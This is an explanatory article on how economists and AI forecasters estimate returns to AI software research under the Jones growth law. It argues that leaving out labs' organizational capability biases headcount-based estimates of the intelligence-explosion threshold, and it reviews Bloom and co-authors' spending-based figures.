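# Staff numbers and organizational capability as the research input in estimates of returns to AI software research

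## How returns to software research are estimated

Economists use "returns to research effort" to measure how much a technology improves when more research goes into it. AI forecasters rely heavily on this number, which largely determines whether AI systems that do AI research would improve their own software at an ever faster pace, a scenario known as a software-driven intelligence explosion. Estimating it requires a record of how much the software improved and a record of how much research went in, and the second is much harder to get right. If an AI lab doubles its staff and its software gets better over the same period, some of the gain may come from the added people and some from the organization they worked in, including its inherited code, its tools for running experiments and its managers' sense of what to try. Estimates usually measure research by the number of people, papers or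 tests, or by the money spent, and attribute the improvement to that measure without separating the two sources.

### The Jones law

Most estimates start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 to explain the growth of whole economies. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, a survey of estimation methods from the research institute Epoch AI, write it as:

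(1/A)(dA/dt) = θA^(−β)I^λ

The left-hand side is the growth rate of A, the proportion by which A rises per year. In software research, A is software efficiency, or how much a program or AI system achieves per unit of computation. If a new training method reaches the same performance with half the computation, A has doubled. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple measure of A, the training needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, a language model from 2019. That training shrank by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so by this measure A rose 700-fold.

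I is the research input, the effort that produces the improvements. The equation works with any unit of effort, and the estimates differ most in the unit they use.

θ is a constant that sets the scale. An analyst who counts researchers in thousands rather than one by one gets a different θ and the same β and λ. It affects how fast efficiency grows but has no bearing on whether growth speeds up or slows down.

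β describes how much harder improvements become as the easy ones run out. With β = 1, a doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate that the same research input can produce from then on. With β = 0 past progress makes no difference.

λ describes what more input buys at a given moment. It is an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent and the others stay fixed. With λ = 1, twice the input gives twice the growth. A value below 1 means that researchers duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which applies the law with the number of researchers as its input, sets λ at 3/4, and a doubling of researchers then raises the growth rate by about 68 percent. With λ = 0 the research input does nothing at all. Erdil and colleagues regard ruling out that value as the least one should ask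 of an input measure, and they report that in practice many measures fail the test.

### From two exponents to one ratio

The key parameter for forecasts is r = λ/β, the returns to research effort, which measures how many times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research input.

Under steady growth there is a shortcut to it. Let efficiency grow at a constant rate g_A and research input at a constant rate g_I. The left-hand side of the Jones law is then constant, so the right-hand side must be constant too. But A^(−β) shrinks at the rate βg_A while I^λ grows at the rate λg_I, and their product stays put only if the two rates cancel:

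λg_I = βg_A, and therefore r = λ/β = g_A/g_I

The naive ratio is the growth rate of a field's efficiency divided by the growth rate of its research input. If efficiency grows at 30 percent a year and research input grows at 20 percent, r is 1.5. The ratio is appealing because it needs only two numbers, and Cunningham and colleagues show that it holds under steady growth even without assuming that β and λ are constant.

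When efficiency and research input both grow exponentially, the data can identify only the ratio of λ to β, because a high λ with a high β fits exactly as well as a low λ with a low β. Estimating θ, β and λ separately requires efficiency measurements from at least four dates and an input whose growth rate varied between them. When growth is not steady, the naive ratio can be misleading, especially if λ is small. Erdil and colleagues therefore treat it as a rough estimate and prefer to fit the whole law, with a term for random noise, where the data allow.

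Some authors define r by cumulative input instead. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson take r to be the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. Under steady growth, both definitions eventually divide g_A by the same number, because the running total of anything that grows exponentially settles into the same growth rate. For example, if a lab begins with 100 researchers and doubles its staff every year, staff runs 100, 200, 400, 800, 1,600, while the total of researcher-years runs 100, 300, 700, 1,500, 3,100. The total triples in the second year, but in the fifth it grows by a factor of 2.07, almost the same as staff.

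They come apart when growth is uneven. If the lab stops hiring, the growth rate of annual input is zero and the naive ratio has no value, yet the total goes on rising, and under the Jones law efficiency goes on rising too, at a declining rate. The exact solution of the law makes the connection clear. Between two dates t₁ and t₂,

A(t₂)^β − A(t₁)^β = βθ∫I^λ dt

so progress depends on research effort added up over time. If λ = 1 and the starting level of efficiency is small enough to ignore, A is proportional to cumulative input raised to the power r, whatever path the input took. For other values of λ the cumulative definition is a safe substitute only when growth is steady.

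### The feedback threshold

So far people do the research and the size of the workforce comes from outside the equation. Now suppose that AI systems do all of it, on a fixed stock of computer hardware. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* handles this case by measuring A as the hours of human-equivalent research that a given amount of computation yields. Total research input is then the hardware stock c times efficiency, or I = cA. Twice the efficiency means twice the researchers on the same chips. Put into the Jones law, this gives

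(1/A)(dA/dt) = θc^λ A^(λ−β)

Whether growth speeds up or slows down depends on the sign of λ − β. If λ is larger than β, so that r is above 1, the growth rate rises with efficiency and each doubling takes less time than the last. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer, though early progress may still be fast. At r = 1, the feedback threshold, growth continues at a constant rate.

Eth and Davidson illustrate the arithmetic with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double software efficiency. The same hardware can then run two copies, which together write two papers a month. The time to the next doubling depends on how many papers it takes. In one version, each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, and in the other, one and a half times as many.

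| Doubling of efficiency | Copies at work | Papers needed (progress slows) | Months taken | Papers needed (progress speeds up) | Months taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.125 |

Research gets harder in both versions. In the one with 2, 6 and 18 papers, difficulty triples while the workforce only doubles, so each doubling takes longer than the last, and r is about 0.63. When the second doubling needs only 3 papers, the workforce grows faster than the difficulty, so the doublings accelerate, and r is about 1.7. The boundary between slowing and accelerating is a sequence of 2, 4 and 8 papers, where every doubling takes two months.

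Taken literally, the accelerating version reaches infinite efficiency after eight months. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, treat such a result as a sign that the model has broken down, since hardware speed is limited and researchers must solve some problems in sequence. They expect r to fall below 1 eventually, as software nears physical limits. The threshold is useful for testing whether progress would speed up at the start, but not for predicting how far the process would go.

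The step I = cA also depends on which kind of efficiency improves. It fits most naturally when AI systems need less computation to run, because proportionally more copies can then run on the same hardware. But many efficiency estimates track the computation needed to train a system, and savings there tend to produce better systems rather than more copies. Chan and colleagues recover the same threshold for training efficiency only by assuming that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to the gain, an assumption they call potentially questionable. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a reason to doubt it. In its model, human researchers remain necessary for the tasks that AI systems cannot do, and each level of capability has a ceiling on research output that adding more copies cannot raise.

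The simple model also leaves out experiments. Epoch AI warns that the model overstates the case for runaway growth if software progress does not greatly reduce the computation that experiments need. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, therefore model research effort as a function of cognitive labor and research computing power, with the outcome depending on how well each can substitute for the other.

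### What the estimates count as research input

Estimates of r for software, and the economic studies on which they build, have used five kinds of input:

- Staff counts take the number of people a lab or field employs. As Cunningham and colleagues point out, the available figures for AI labs cover all employees, and not everyone on the payroll does research.
- Author counts take the number of different people who published on a topic in a given period. Erdil and colleagues drew theirs from OpenAlex, a database of scholarly publications.
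- Paper counts take the number of publications, regardless of how many people or months went into each.
- Test counts take the number of trials that developers ran on proposed changes. They are available for Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose volunteers test changes on a shared public platform.
- Deflated spending takes research budgets and divides out the price of research. Dividing by a wage for skilled workers turns dollars into a number of people, the "effective researchers" of the economics literature.

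Deflated spending can measure more than labor. Chan and colleagues note that research spending pays for physical capital as well as people's time, so an r estimated from spending describes what happens when all the inputs grow together. Cunningham and colleagues would deflate a lab's entire research budget by a price index covering everything it buys. If the lab spends its money efficiently, growth in the deflated budget equals the average growth rate of researchers, computing power for experiments and computing power for running AI researchers, weighted by their shares of spending. Nobody outside the labs has the figures to do this properly. Compute prices also fall quickly while wages do not, and no existing price index fits that mixture.

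An input measure can be badly incomplete and still give the right r. If a count always includes one researcher in three, it grows at the same rate as the full total. The estimate goes wrong when the missing part grows at a different rate from the measured part. Erdil and colleagues illustrate this with the choice between narrow and broad measures. The number of people working on the leading chess programs can grow far faster than the number working on game-playing programs worldwide because it starts from a smaller base, and faster input growth lowers the naive ratio for the same improvement in software. They also list influences that a count of researchers can miss altogether, such as discoveries in neighbouring fields, better equipment and more computing power for experiments.

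### Organizational capability

Organizational capability (H) also belongs on that list. It is the accumulated infrastructure, tooling, routines, shared knowledge and management that help a given number of researchers produce more. It is easiest to see in a hypothetical but typical AI lab.

The lab has a training codebase, the shared code it uses to build its models. A researcher can try a new idea by changing a few dozen lines and have a working trial the same day, whereas at a lab without such a codebase she might first spend a month writing the necessary software. The lab also has an experiment scheduler, which queues jobs across thousands of chips, restarts those that crash and stores the results where colleagues can find them. Finally, it has a process for deciding which runs get compute, perhaps a weekly meeting with agreed standards for the results a small trial needs before the lab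 approves a large one. A new researcher benefits from all three on her first day, and the lab keeps them when she leaves.

H and A can be hard to separate. If engineers rewrite the codebase to waste less of each chip's time, training the same model takes less computation, which is a gain in A. If they rewrite it so that researchers can try twice as many ideas in a week, A does not rise immediately but grows faster afterward. Chan and colleagues include "improved research management and operations" among software advances, which would count part of H as output. That is reasonable for a broad notion of progress. However, the efficiency series behind most estimates measure the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Better management does not affect that measure until it has led to better algorithms, so it works as an input when estimating r.

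The five measures capture this input poorly. Staff, author and paper counts omit it. Spending includes engineers' salaries in the year they build a scheduler, but nothing for the later years in which everyone else uses it. Test counts probably capture some of it, since a lab with good tooling runs more tests with the same people, but having more staff can also raise the count.

The case for the cumulative form of r shows a hint of the same problem. Forethought supports it partly with experience curves, the tendency of a product's cost to fall by a steady percentage each time cumulative production doubles, as with solar panels and transistors. Economists often attribute those curves more to workers and organizations learning by doing than to formal research. Eth and Davidson acknowledge the difference but argue that the underlying principle is probably similar. It may well be, but then part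 of what accumulates along with the research is the organization's competence. If a lab built up its codebase, scheduler and habits over the same years in which it hired, anyone using a naive ratio would credit the hires with all of the improvement. The size of the error would depend on how fast the uncounted part had grown.

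## What leaving out organizational capability does to the estimate

An analyst can work out how far an uncounted input distorts r by adding that input to the Jones law and calculating the estimate that a fit without it would give. Erdil and colleagues consider the general problem. They suppose that the Jones law holds and that the analyst has a correct series for efficiency but does not know which series to use for research input, and they list four ways the analyst could choose wrongly.

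An estimate can be wrong because the input measure leaves out an influence on efficiency, as a headcount leaves out organizational capability, or because it covers too narrow or too broad a field. Prices are another source of error. In a field that already receives a lot of money, extra spending drives up researchers' wages, so twice the budget buys less than twice the research. Dividing spending by wages corrects for some of this, but Erdil and colleagues cite an argument by Ekerdt and Wu that the researchers a field adds may be less productive than those it already has. Finally, the relationship between a count and the research it stands for can change. A reform of patent law may alter how many patents companies file without altering how much research they do. An analyst who uses patents as the input will then find that efficiency hardly responds to the input, and will estimate too low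 a λ.

Erdil and colleagues consider these problems largely intractable with current techniques. An analyst could try several input series and keep the one that best explains the efficiency data, but often can't rule out λ = 0 with any of them. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors had the same difficulty in a 2020 study of research productivity. They wanted to include the falling price of artificial light, but left it out because they did not know how to build a research series that covered all the work that had made light cheaper, including work on electric generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs.

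Erdil and colleagues point out that omissions can also distort the output measure. Economists estimate a country's stock of ideas from its total factor productivity, the part of output that labor and capital do not explain. In a 2022 paper, Charles Jones separated out the losses from putting labor and capital to poor uses. Once economists attribute some productivity growth to better allocation, they attribute less to ideas, and the estimated return to research falls.

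### Adding organizational capability to the Jones law

The derivation that follows is this reference's own, and so are its examples, whose growth rates are invented. Take headcount L as the measured input and let organizational capability H multiply what the staff achieve:

(1/A)(dA/dt) = θA^(−β)L^λH^η

The new exponent η is the elasticity of progress with respect to organizational capability. With η = 0.3, a lab that doubles H while its staff and software stay the same makes progress about 23 percent faster.

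Organizational capability, H, has no natural unit, so its elasticity η can be interpreted only together with the growth rate of H. If one analyst's index of H is the square of another's, it grows twice as fast and has half the elasticity, so the product ηg_H is the same for both. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* makes the corresponding point about the level of AI technology, for which the data identify only the ratios of the elasticities.

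Under steady growth the right-hand side of the law must stay constant, as before, so the growth contributed by staff and organization has to balance the rising difficulty of research:

λg_L + ηg_H = βg_A

Dividing by βg_L gives the naive ratio that an analyst would compute from staff and efficiency alone:

g_A/g_L = (λ + ηg_H/g_L)/β

If a lab adds researchers while its organization stays the same, the return to adding them is λ/β. The naive ratio exceeds that return by a factor of 1 + (η/λ)(g_H/g_L).

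Omitting growth in organizational capability (H) distorts the estimate even when H grows at the same rate as the staff, because H multiplies everyone's work. An incomplete headcount, by contrast, does not distort the estimate as long as the number of uncounted researchers grows at the same rate as the number counted.

### Four histories of the same lab

The size of the distortion depends on what drove H, and there are at least four possibilities.

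If a lab grows while its tools and management stay the same, H^η is constant and can be absorbed into θ. The law then has its original form, and the fitted r is the correct value, λ/β.

H may instead rise with software efficiency, because better AI systems help write the lab's internal tools. Let H = A^ψ, so a 1 percent rise in efficiency raises H by ψ percent. The terms A^(−β) and H^η then combine into A^(−(β−ηψ)). An analyst who fits the law without H finds an exponent of β − ηψ instead of the true β, and concludes that good ideas are running out more slowly than they are. The fitted return is λ/(β − ηψ), if ηψ is smaller than β.

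In a third lab, organizational capability H grows with the number of staff L. A company of a thousand people can employ specialists in cluster scheduling that a company of fifty cannot. If H = L^φ, then L^λH^η becomes L^(λ+ηφ). An analyst who leaves out H therefore estimates the return as (λ + ηφ)/β, which credits extra researchers with some progress that came from the organization around them.

H may also grow with calendar time, at a rate h that doesn't depend on the lab's size. Open-source tools improve, suppliers offer better cloud services, and managers everywhere learn how to run large training projects. The fitted return is then (λ + ηh/g_L)/β. Slower hiring raises this number, even though it doesn't change how useful a researcher is. The number would be positive even if λ were zero and the researchers contributed nothing, so ruling out λ = 0 also guards against this extreme case.

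| How H behaved | Fitted r | Return if H is now frozen | Return if H keeps behaving as before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | λ/β | λ/β | λ/β |
| Followed software, H = A^ψ | λ/(β − ηψ) | λ/β | λ/(β − ηψ) |
| Followed staff, H = L^φ | (λ + ηφ)/β | λ/β | (λ + ηφ)/β |
| Grew with calendar time at rate h | (λ + ηh/g_L)/β | λ/β | λ/β, plus growth from outside |

The last two columns matter for forecasts. If AI systems take over the research inside an organization that has stopped improving, the return is λ/β, whatever happened in the past. If H keeps changing with software or staff as it did before, with AI workers now counted as staff, the fitted number still applies without adjustment.

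If H instead grows with calendar time, it keeps growing regardless of what the AI systems do. With AI labor proportional to efficiency and λ below β, the growth rate of efficiency settles at a constant ηh/(β − λ). This may be much faster than progress under human researchers, but the feedback loop does not increase it further.

### A worked example

Suppose that efficiency grows at a logarithmic rate of 1.0 a year, staff at 0.5 and organizational capability at 0.6. Each year, efficiency is then multiplied by about 2.7, staff by about 1.65 and organizational capability by about 1.8.

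An analyst who counts only staff divides 1.0 by 0.5 and gets a naive ratio of 2.0, well above the feedback threshold. To find the return with H frozen, the analyst must convert the growth of H into the staff growth that would have had the same effect, which is (η/λ) times 0.6, and add it to the 0.5. If η is half of λ, the converted growth is 0.3, so research input grew at 0.8 a year in staff terms and the return is 1.0/0.8, or 1.25. If η equals λ, research input grew at 1.1 a year and the return is 0.91. The return is therefore above the threshold in the first case and below it in the second, even though the lab's records of staff and efficiency are the same in both.

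An analyst cannot tell from records of staff and efficiency alone which of the four histories produced them. With η at half of λ and λ/β at 1.25, the naive ratio is 2.0 if H followed software with ψ = 0.6, followed staff with φ = 1.2, or grew with the calendar at h = 0.6. It is also 2.0 if H never changed and λ/β was 2.0. The logarithms of staff and efficiency plot as straight lines with the same two slopes in all four cases.

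Uneven staff growth only partly helps an analyst tell these histories apart. If the lab stops hiring while H grows with the calendar, efficiency growth falls from 1.0 a year and levels off at ηh/β, which is 0.375. In the other three histories it declines toward zero, so a hiring freeze could reveal the calendar effect, given enough years of data. But when H follows software or staff, the law without H keeps exactly the Jones form and only its exponents change. However erratic the hiring was, an analyst cannot use data on staff and efficiency to distinguish those histories from a constant H without a measure of H itself or independent knowledge of λ or β.

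Even the calendar effect is hard to detect, because research series tend to rise together. Erdil and colleagues show that if the logarithms of efficiency and input have a correlation of ρ, the effective sample for separating λ from β is the actual sample multiplied by 1 − ρ². In American data on productivity and researchers the correlation is 0.974, which reduces 67 years of observations to the equivalent of about three. Adding a time trend would introduce a third series that rises with the other two. Hiring may also respond to how promising the research looks. If a lab expands because its researchers expect improvements, the expansion and the improvements will coincide whether or not the new staff caused them.

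For a real estimate the useful quantity is the break-even point. A naive ratio above 1 stays above 1 with H frozen only if

(η/λ)(g_H/g_L) < naive ratio − 1

The left-hand side is the contribution of organizational growth divided by that of staff growth. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses headcount growth at AI labs, 0.86 a year, as its research input. Dividing efficiency growth of 0.92 by this figure gives a return of 1.07. If organizational growth contributed just 7 percent as much as staff growth, the return would fall to the threshold of 1. If H had grown as fast as headcount and η were half of λ, the return with H held constant would be about 0.71.

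The paper's 95 percent interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52, so an error of this size lies well within it. Most of that uncertainty comes from the rate of efficiency progress, which could be higher or lower than assumed, whereas omitted growth in H can only have pushed the estimate up. The paper's simulations draw the growth of research input from a range of 0.64 to 1.15. If the organization contributed more than about a third as much as staff, input growth measured in staff terms would be above the top of that range.

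Estimates further from the threshold of 1 are less likely to cross it when organizational capability is included. The central estimates in the paper's comparison of published work all lie between 0.8 and 4. For a return of 4 to fall to 1, organizational growth would have had to contribute three times as much as growth in staff, and hardly anyone would give tooling and management that much weight. Studies of firms can help estimate η and the growth rate of H, and the break-even rule shows how strong that evidence would need to be for a given estimate to fall to 1.

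Switching from headcount to a broader measure of effort does not remove the problem. Cunningham and colleagues weight researchers and the two kinds of computing power by their shares of spending. These shares add up to 1 because the model assumes that doubling all three inputs doubles research effort. An inherited codebase takes up none of this year's budget, so its growth gets no weight, and any progress it causes is counted in the estimated return to the other three inputs. Cunningham and colleagues also assume that every research input interacts with the existing stock of algorithms in the same way, so that they can use the record of human research to predict the effect of AI research. The prediction then includes the contribution of organizational capability (H), which is justified only if the AI workforce builds up H as the human one did.

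### When headcount overstates the input

Using headcount can also bias the estimate in the opposite direction. Suppose a lab hires its best candidates first, and average ability falls by 0.1 a year as it expands. In the example, staff still grow at 0.5, but total research ability grows at only 0.4. Leaving H aside, the return to researchers of constant ability is 1.0/0.4, or 2.5, so the naive ratio of 2.0 understates it. The higher figure may be the relevant one for AI researchers, because every copy of a system is as able as the first.

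A λ below 1 already allows for crowding, meaning duplicated work and poor coordination. A fit to headcount includes those losses, as it should for a forecast about hiring more people. It understates the return for AI systems only if they would duplicate less work or coordinate better than people do. Rapid hiring can also do damage that a constant λ does not capture, such as breaking up teams that work well or overloading the people who review experiments. In the equation, this damage is a fall in H, which lowers the naive ratio.

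The two errors can occur together and partly cancel. If ability falls at 0.1 a year, H rises at 0.6 and η is half of λ, then research input, measured in researchers of constant ability, grows at 0.5 − 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.7 a year, and the return is about 1.43. If ability instead fell at 0.3 a year, the errors would cancel exactly and the naive ratio of 2.0 would be right.

### When AI labor builds the organization

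Freezing H is a severe assumption. People build codebases and schedulers, and AI systems that can do the work of researchers could presumably build them too. A simple way to include this is to let labor add to H while some of it decays:

dH/dt = sL − δH

Here s is the amount of H that each worker adds in a year, and δ is the fraction of H that is lost each year as code goes out of date and people forget what they learned. If a fixed share of the staff works full time on infrastructure, this reduces research by a constant factor, which is included in θ.

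Consider the human period first. If staff grow at a constant rate g_L, H per worker settles at a level where H grows just as fast as staff. Setting sL − δH equal to g_L·H gives

H/L = s/(g_L + δ)

H then moves in step with staff, so φ is 1 and the historical fit yields (λ + η)/β. (In the worked example H grew slightly faster than staff, which in this model happens only while a lab is still catching up to its settled level.)

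Now let AI systems do all the work on fixed hardware, so that L = cA. Write x for H per worker. Substituting L = cA and H = xcA into the law gives

(1/A)(dA/dt) = θc^(λ+η) x^η A^(λ+η−β)

Whether growth accelerates depends on the last exponent. If λ + η is larger than β, growth eventually passes any ceiling. While growth stayed below a ceiling, H per worker would stay above a floor, because it falls only when the workforce grows quickly. Efficiency would therefore keep rising, and the power of A would eventually push growth past the ceiling. If λ + η is smaller than β, growth falls toward zero, because the power of A keeps falling while decay limits H per worker to s/δ in the long run. If λ + η equals β, growth settles at a constant rate.

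If AI labor keeps building organizational capability, H, acceleration requires λ + η > β, or equivalently (λ + η)/β > 1. That ratio is the historical fit if H grew in step with staff, so an estimate that ignored H still correctly shows whether the threshold is met. In the example with η = λ, the return is 0.91 if H is frozen and 1.82 if AI labor keeps building it. An analyst who knew every growth rate and both exponents would still have to decide which case applies to the AI-staffed institution.

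The condition does not depend on s. AI workers could be ten times worse than people at building organizations, and progress would be slower but the threshold would be the same. The threshold changes only if AI workers contribute nothing to building organizations. In that case H also decays, but with δ = 0.1 and η = 0.3 the decay slows progress by only about 3 percent a year.

Growth theory has a general version of this result. An input is accumulable if the process can produce more of it, as an economy produces machines. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) shows that growth becomes explosive when the accumulable inputs together have increasing returns, and that it can fall back to a slower-than-exponential path when one of them stops being accumulable. Freezing H makes it non-accumulable in this sense. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin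 and colleagues, 2026) studies research sectors that feed one another and an economy that finances them. It finds that growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, even if no single loop is strong enough alone.

Cunningham and colleagues report the test that goes with that finding, and it provides a check on the derivation. Set up a matrix whose entries give the percentage by which each stock's annual increase rises when one of the stocks rises by 1 percent. Acceleration occurs if the matrix's largest eigenvalue, a measure of the combined strength of all the loops, is above 1. For the two stocks here, leaving out decay, the entries are:

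| | 1 percent more A | 1 percent more H |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on dA/dt | 1 + λ − β | η |
| Effect on dH/dt | 1 | 0 |

The eigenvalues μ solve μ² − (1 + λ − β)μ − η = 0. At μ = 1 the left-hand side equals β − λ − η, which is negative exactly when λ + η exceeds β. In that case the larger eigenvalue is above 1, which agrees with the result of the direct argument.

### Organization per worker falls as growth speeds up

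In this model, the historical fit gives the right threshold but exaggerates how strongly growth accelerates beyond it. H per worker settles near s/(g + δ), where g is the growth rate of the AI workforce. Faster workforce growth therefore lowers organizational capability per worker, because new workers arrive before earlier ones have built much of it.

If δ = 0.1, η = 0.3 and growth rises from 0.5 to 5 a year, H per worker falls by a factor of (5 + 0.1)/(0.5 + 0.1), or 8.5. Since 8.5^0.3 is about 1.9, progress is a little over half as fast as it would have been if H per worker had not fallen, and the lab grows at 5 a year instead of about 9.5. The factor of 8.5 compares settled levels, which H per worker takes roughly 20 months to reach when growth is 0.5 a year but only about ten weeks when it is 5. During a rapid rise in growth, H per worker would therefore be somewhat above its settled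 level, and the drag somewhat smaller.

Once growth is fast enough for decay to be negligible, H per worker is inversely proportional to g. Putting that into the law gives

g^(1+η) ∝ A^(λ+η−β)

so that g rises as A to the power (λ + η − β)/(1 + η). A forecaster who applied the historical fit directly would leave out the division by 1 + η. With η = 0.3 the correct exponent is about 23 percent smaller.

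That weakens the acceleration without stopping it. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives a test for whether a growth equation reaches infinite efficiency in finite time: add up the time needed for each small gain, over all levels of A, and see whether the total is finite. It is finite whenever dA/dt rises as a power of A greater than 1, and here that remains true as long as λ + η exceeds β. (Ord uses the letter r for the exponent 1 + λ − β in the model without H. It passes 1 at the same point as λ/β but otherwise takes different values.)

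Ord's main concern is the generation time, the time it takes to go once around the feedback loop. He shows that growth cannot reach a vertical asymptote unless the generation time shrinks toward zero. In the equation for H, a worker's contribution takes effect at once. This is a generous assumption, because a new training codebase may need months of use before researchers trust its results.

Suppose that labor spent on H takes a fixed time τ to become useful, and that λ is below β while λ + η is above it. Within any period of length τ, the H in use depends only on labor supplied before the period began. Adding AI researchers during the period cannot raise H, and because λ is below β, they cannot keep growth accelerating on their own. Efficiency therefore never reaches an asymptote, but it eventually grows faster than any exponential, because in the long run the logarithm of A is multiplied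 by η/(β − λ) in each period τ. This is double-exponential growth, one of the patterns that Ord places between ordinary exponential growth and a singularity. In the example with η equal to λ, the multiplier is 10, so progress would still be extraordinarily fast until the software neared its physical limits.

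## Research spending divided by wages: Bloom and co-authors

Research spending measures more of an organization's inputs than headcount does, because it includes support staff, equipment and tools. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) produced the most influential estimates based on spending in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They divided research spending by the wage of skilled workers, called the result the effective number of researchers, and compared its growth with progress in computer chips, crop yields, medicine and the US economy as a whole. In all these areas, research effort rose steeply and progress per effective researcher fell.

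### Converting money into researchers

In the working-paper version, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) define research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the effective number of researchers working on it. Under the Jones law with λ = 1, research productivity equals θA^(−β), so it falls by about β percent for every 1 percent rise in A. If it stayed constant, β would be zero and a fixed number of researchers could keep a technology growing exponentially. Many growth models assume constant research productivity, and Bloom and colleagues set out to test that assumption.

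If a field spends $300 million a year on research and a skilled worker earns $50,000 a year, the field has 6,000 effective researchers. If spending later triples while the wage doubles, the number rises only to 9,000.

Bloom and colleagues prefer research spending divided by wages to a count of researchers, partly because it accounts for differences in talent. A lab that expands by hiring less able people pays them less, so its spending rises by less than its headcount. Spending also covers equipment and materials, which a headcount leaves out.

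Bloom and co-authors divide research spending by a wage because of a result in growth theory. Suppose research uses up ordinary goods, such as instruments and materials, and a country always devotes the same share of its output to research. As technology improves, output grows, and so does the quantity of goods going into research. Dividing the rate of progress by that quantity would make research look less and less productive, even if a fixed population kept technology growing at a constant rate. Wages rise with technology too, so dividing spending by wages removes the false trend.

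Bloom and colleagues use the average income of American men with at least four years of college as the wage. They acknowledge that the average graduate may become less talented as more people attend college. Graduate wages would then rise more slowly than the pay for a given level of talent, and dividing by them would overstate the number of effective researchers in later years. They repeated their calculations with GDP per person as the divisor and got similar results.

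They also set λ to 1, partly because spending already adjusts for talent and partly because economists disagree about the right value. The choice has little effect on r, since under steady growth, setting λ to 3/4 would also make the estimated β three-quarters as large.

### Computer chips

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years, or grows 35 percent a year. Bloom and colleagues measured the research input by adding up the spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of semiconductor equipment. Between 1971 and 2014, the effective number of researchers rose by a factor of 18, or 6.8 percent a year, while chips kept improving at a steady rate. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 18.

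The naive ratio is nevertheless 35/6.8, or about 5.1, meaning that transistor density doubled about five times for each doubling of research. Research productivity falls whenever β is positive, and here β is only about 0.19, so ideas can become much harder to find while r stays far above 1.

The ratio depends heavily on whose spending the analyst counts. Bloom and colleagues report the growth rate of research effort under several definitions, and the last column below shows 35 percent divided by each rate.

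| Spending counted | Increase in effective researchers, 1971–2014 | Growth per year | Naive ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 18-fold | 6.8% | 5.1 |
| Each firm's research weighted by its share of patents in semiconductors | 8-fold | 4.8% | 7.3 |
| All research by semiconductor firms, with less weight on conglomerates and newer specialist firms | 26-fold | 7.6% | 4.6 |
| Intel alone, weighted by patents | 347-fold | 13.6% | 2.6 |

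Intel's research grew so fast because the company was new. In 1971 it accounted for 0.4 percent of the industry's research spending. An analyst who tracked only Intel would miss most of the early research and halve the estimated return. Current estimates for AI labs could be too low for the same reason, since those labs also started small and drew on research done elsewhere.

The value of r depends on how the analyst measures the technology. Halving the width of a transistor lets four times as many fit in the same area, so measuring width instead of density would halve both the growth rate and r. The feedback threshold of 1 applies only when A measures how much research the technology itself can do, so a ratio of 5.1 for chips does not mean that chip research is well past the threshold.

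Whether ideas are getting "harder" to find also depends on the benchmark. An early response, Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, asked why constant exponential growth should be the standard. Bloom and colleagues concede that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title. Measured in transistors added per chip, each effective researcher's annual contribution rose by about 28 percent a year. The estimate of r is the same under either benchmark.

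Omitted inputs matter more for r than for the paper's main claim. Bloom and colleagues consider whether discoveries in another field, such as materials science, improved chips without appearing in the semiconductor budget. They reply that such spillovers would raise measured research productivity, so the true decline must be at least as steep as the one they found. The same reasoning applies to organizational capability. If chip firms were also becoming better organized, ideas were getting harder to find even faster than measured, and the return to research spending alone was below 5.1. The estimate of r could instead be too low if the data miss more research in the early years than in the later ones, because measured input would then grow too fast.

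### The US economy

For the economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues measure output by total factor productivity. They measure research input as national investment in "intellectual property products" divided by the graduate wage. This investment is mainly in research and development but also includes software, books, music and films. The input rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, or 4.3 percent a year. Productivity growth was somewhat lower at the end of the period than at the start, so research productivity fell by a factor of 41.

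Erdil and colleagues give the paper's central estimate as β ≈ 3.1 with λ = 1, which makes r about 0.32. Doubling research then raises productivity by about 25 percent in the long run. From 1948 to 2014, productivity grew by 1.41 percent a year and research input by 5.15 percent, which gives a similar naive ratio of 0.27.

Part of the gap between this figure and the one for chips may come from research being spread across products. Several economists argued in the late 1990s that a growing economy adds new products and divides its researchers among them. The number of researchers per product could then stay constant even as the total rose, and r for any one product would be higher than the aggregate figure. Bloom and colleagues studied chips, crops and diseases separately to address this objection. They found that research productivity fell there too, by about 5 percent a year for seed yields,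 and that it also fell in more than 85 percent of the firms they sampled.

Another problem with the aggregate figure is that its input series omits research done abroad, which also benefits American productivity. Including it would lower r if foreign research grew faster than American research and raise r if it grew more slowly.

### What a budget records about an organization

A budget counts engineers' salaries only in the year they build a tool, so it measures each year's investment in organizational capability but misses the accumulated stock. This affects the timing of an estimate. For example, half of a lab's 100 employees might spend a year building a shared codebase. If all 100 do research with it the next year, progress might more than double. Because spending was the same in both years, an analyst would conclude that ideas had become easier to find.

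Adding a measure of the stock, H, to the equation would correct the omission but could count some spending twice. The salaries of the engineers who build tools would enter once as part of research spending and again through the software they built. This distorts r if tool-building's share of the budget changes, but not if the share stays constant, because the rest of the budget then grows at the same rate as the total.

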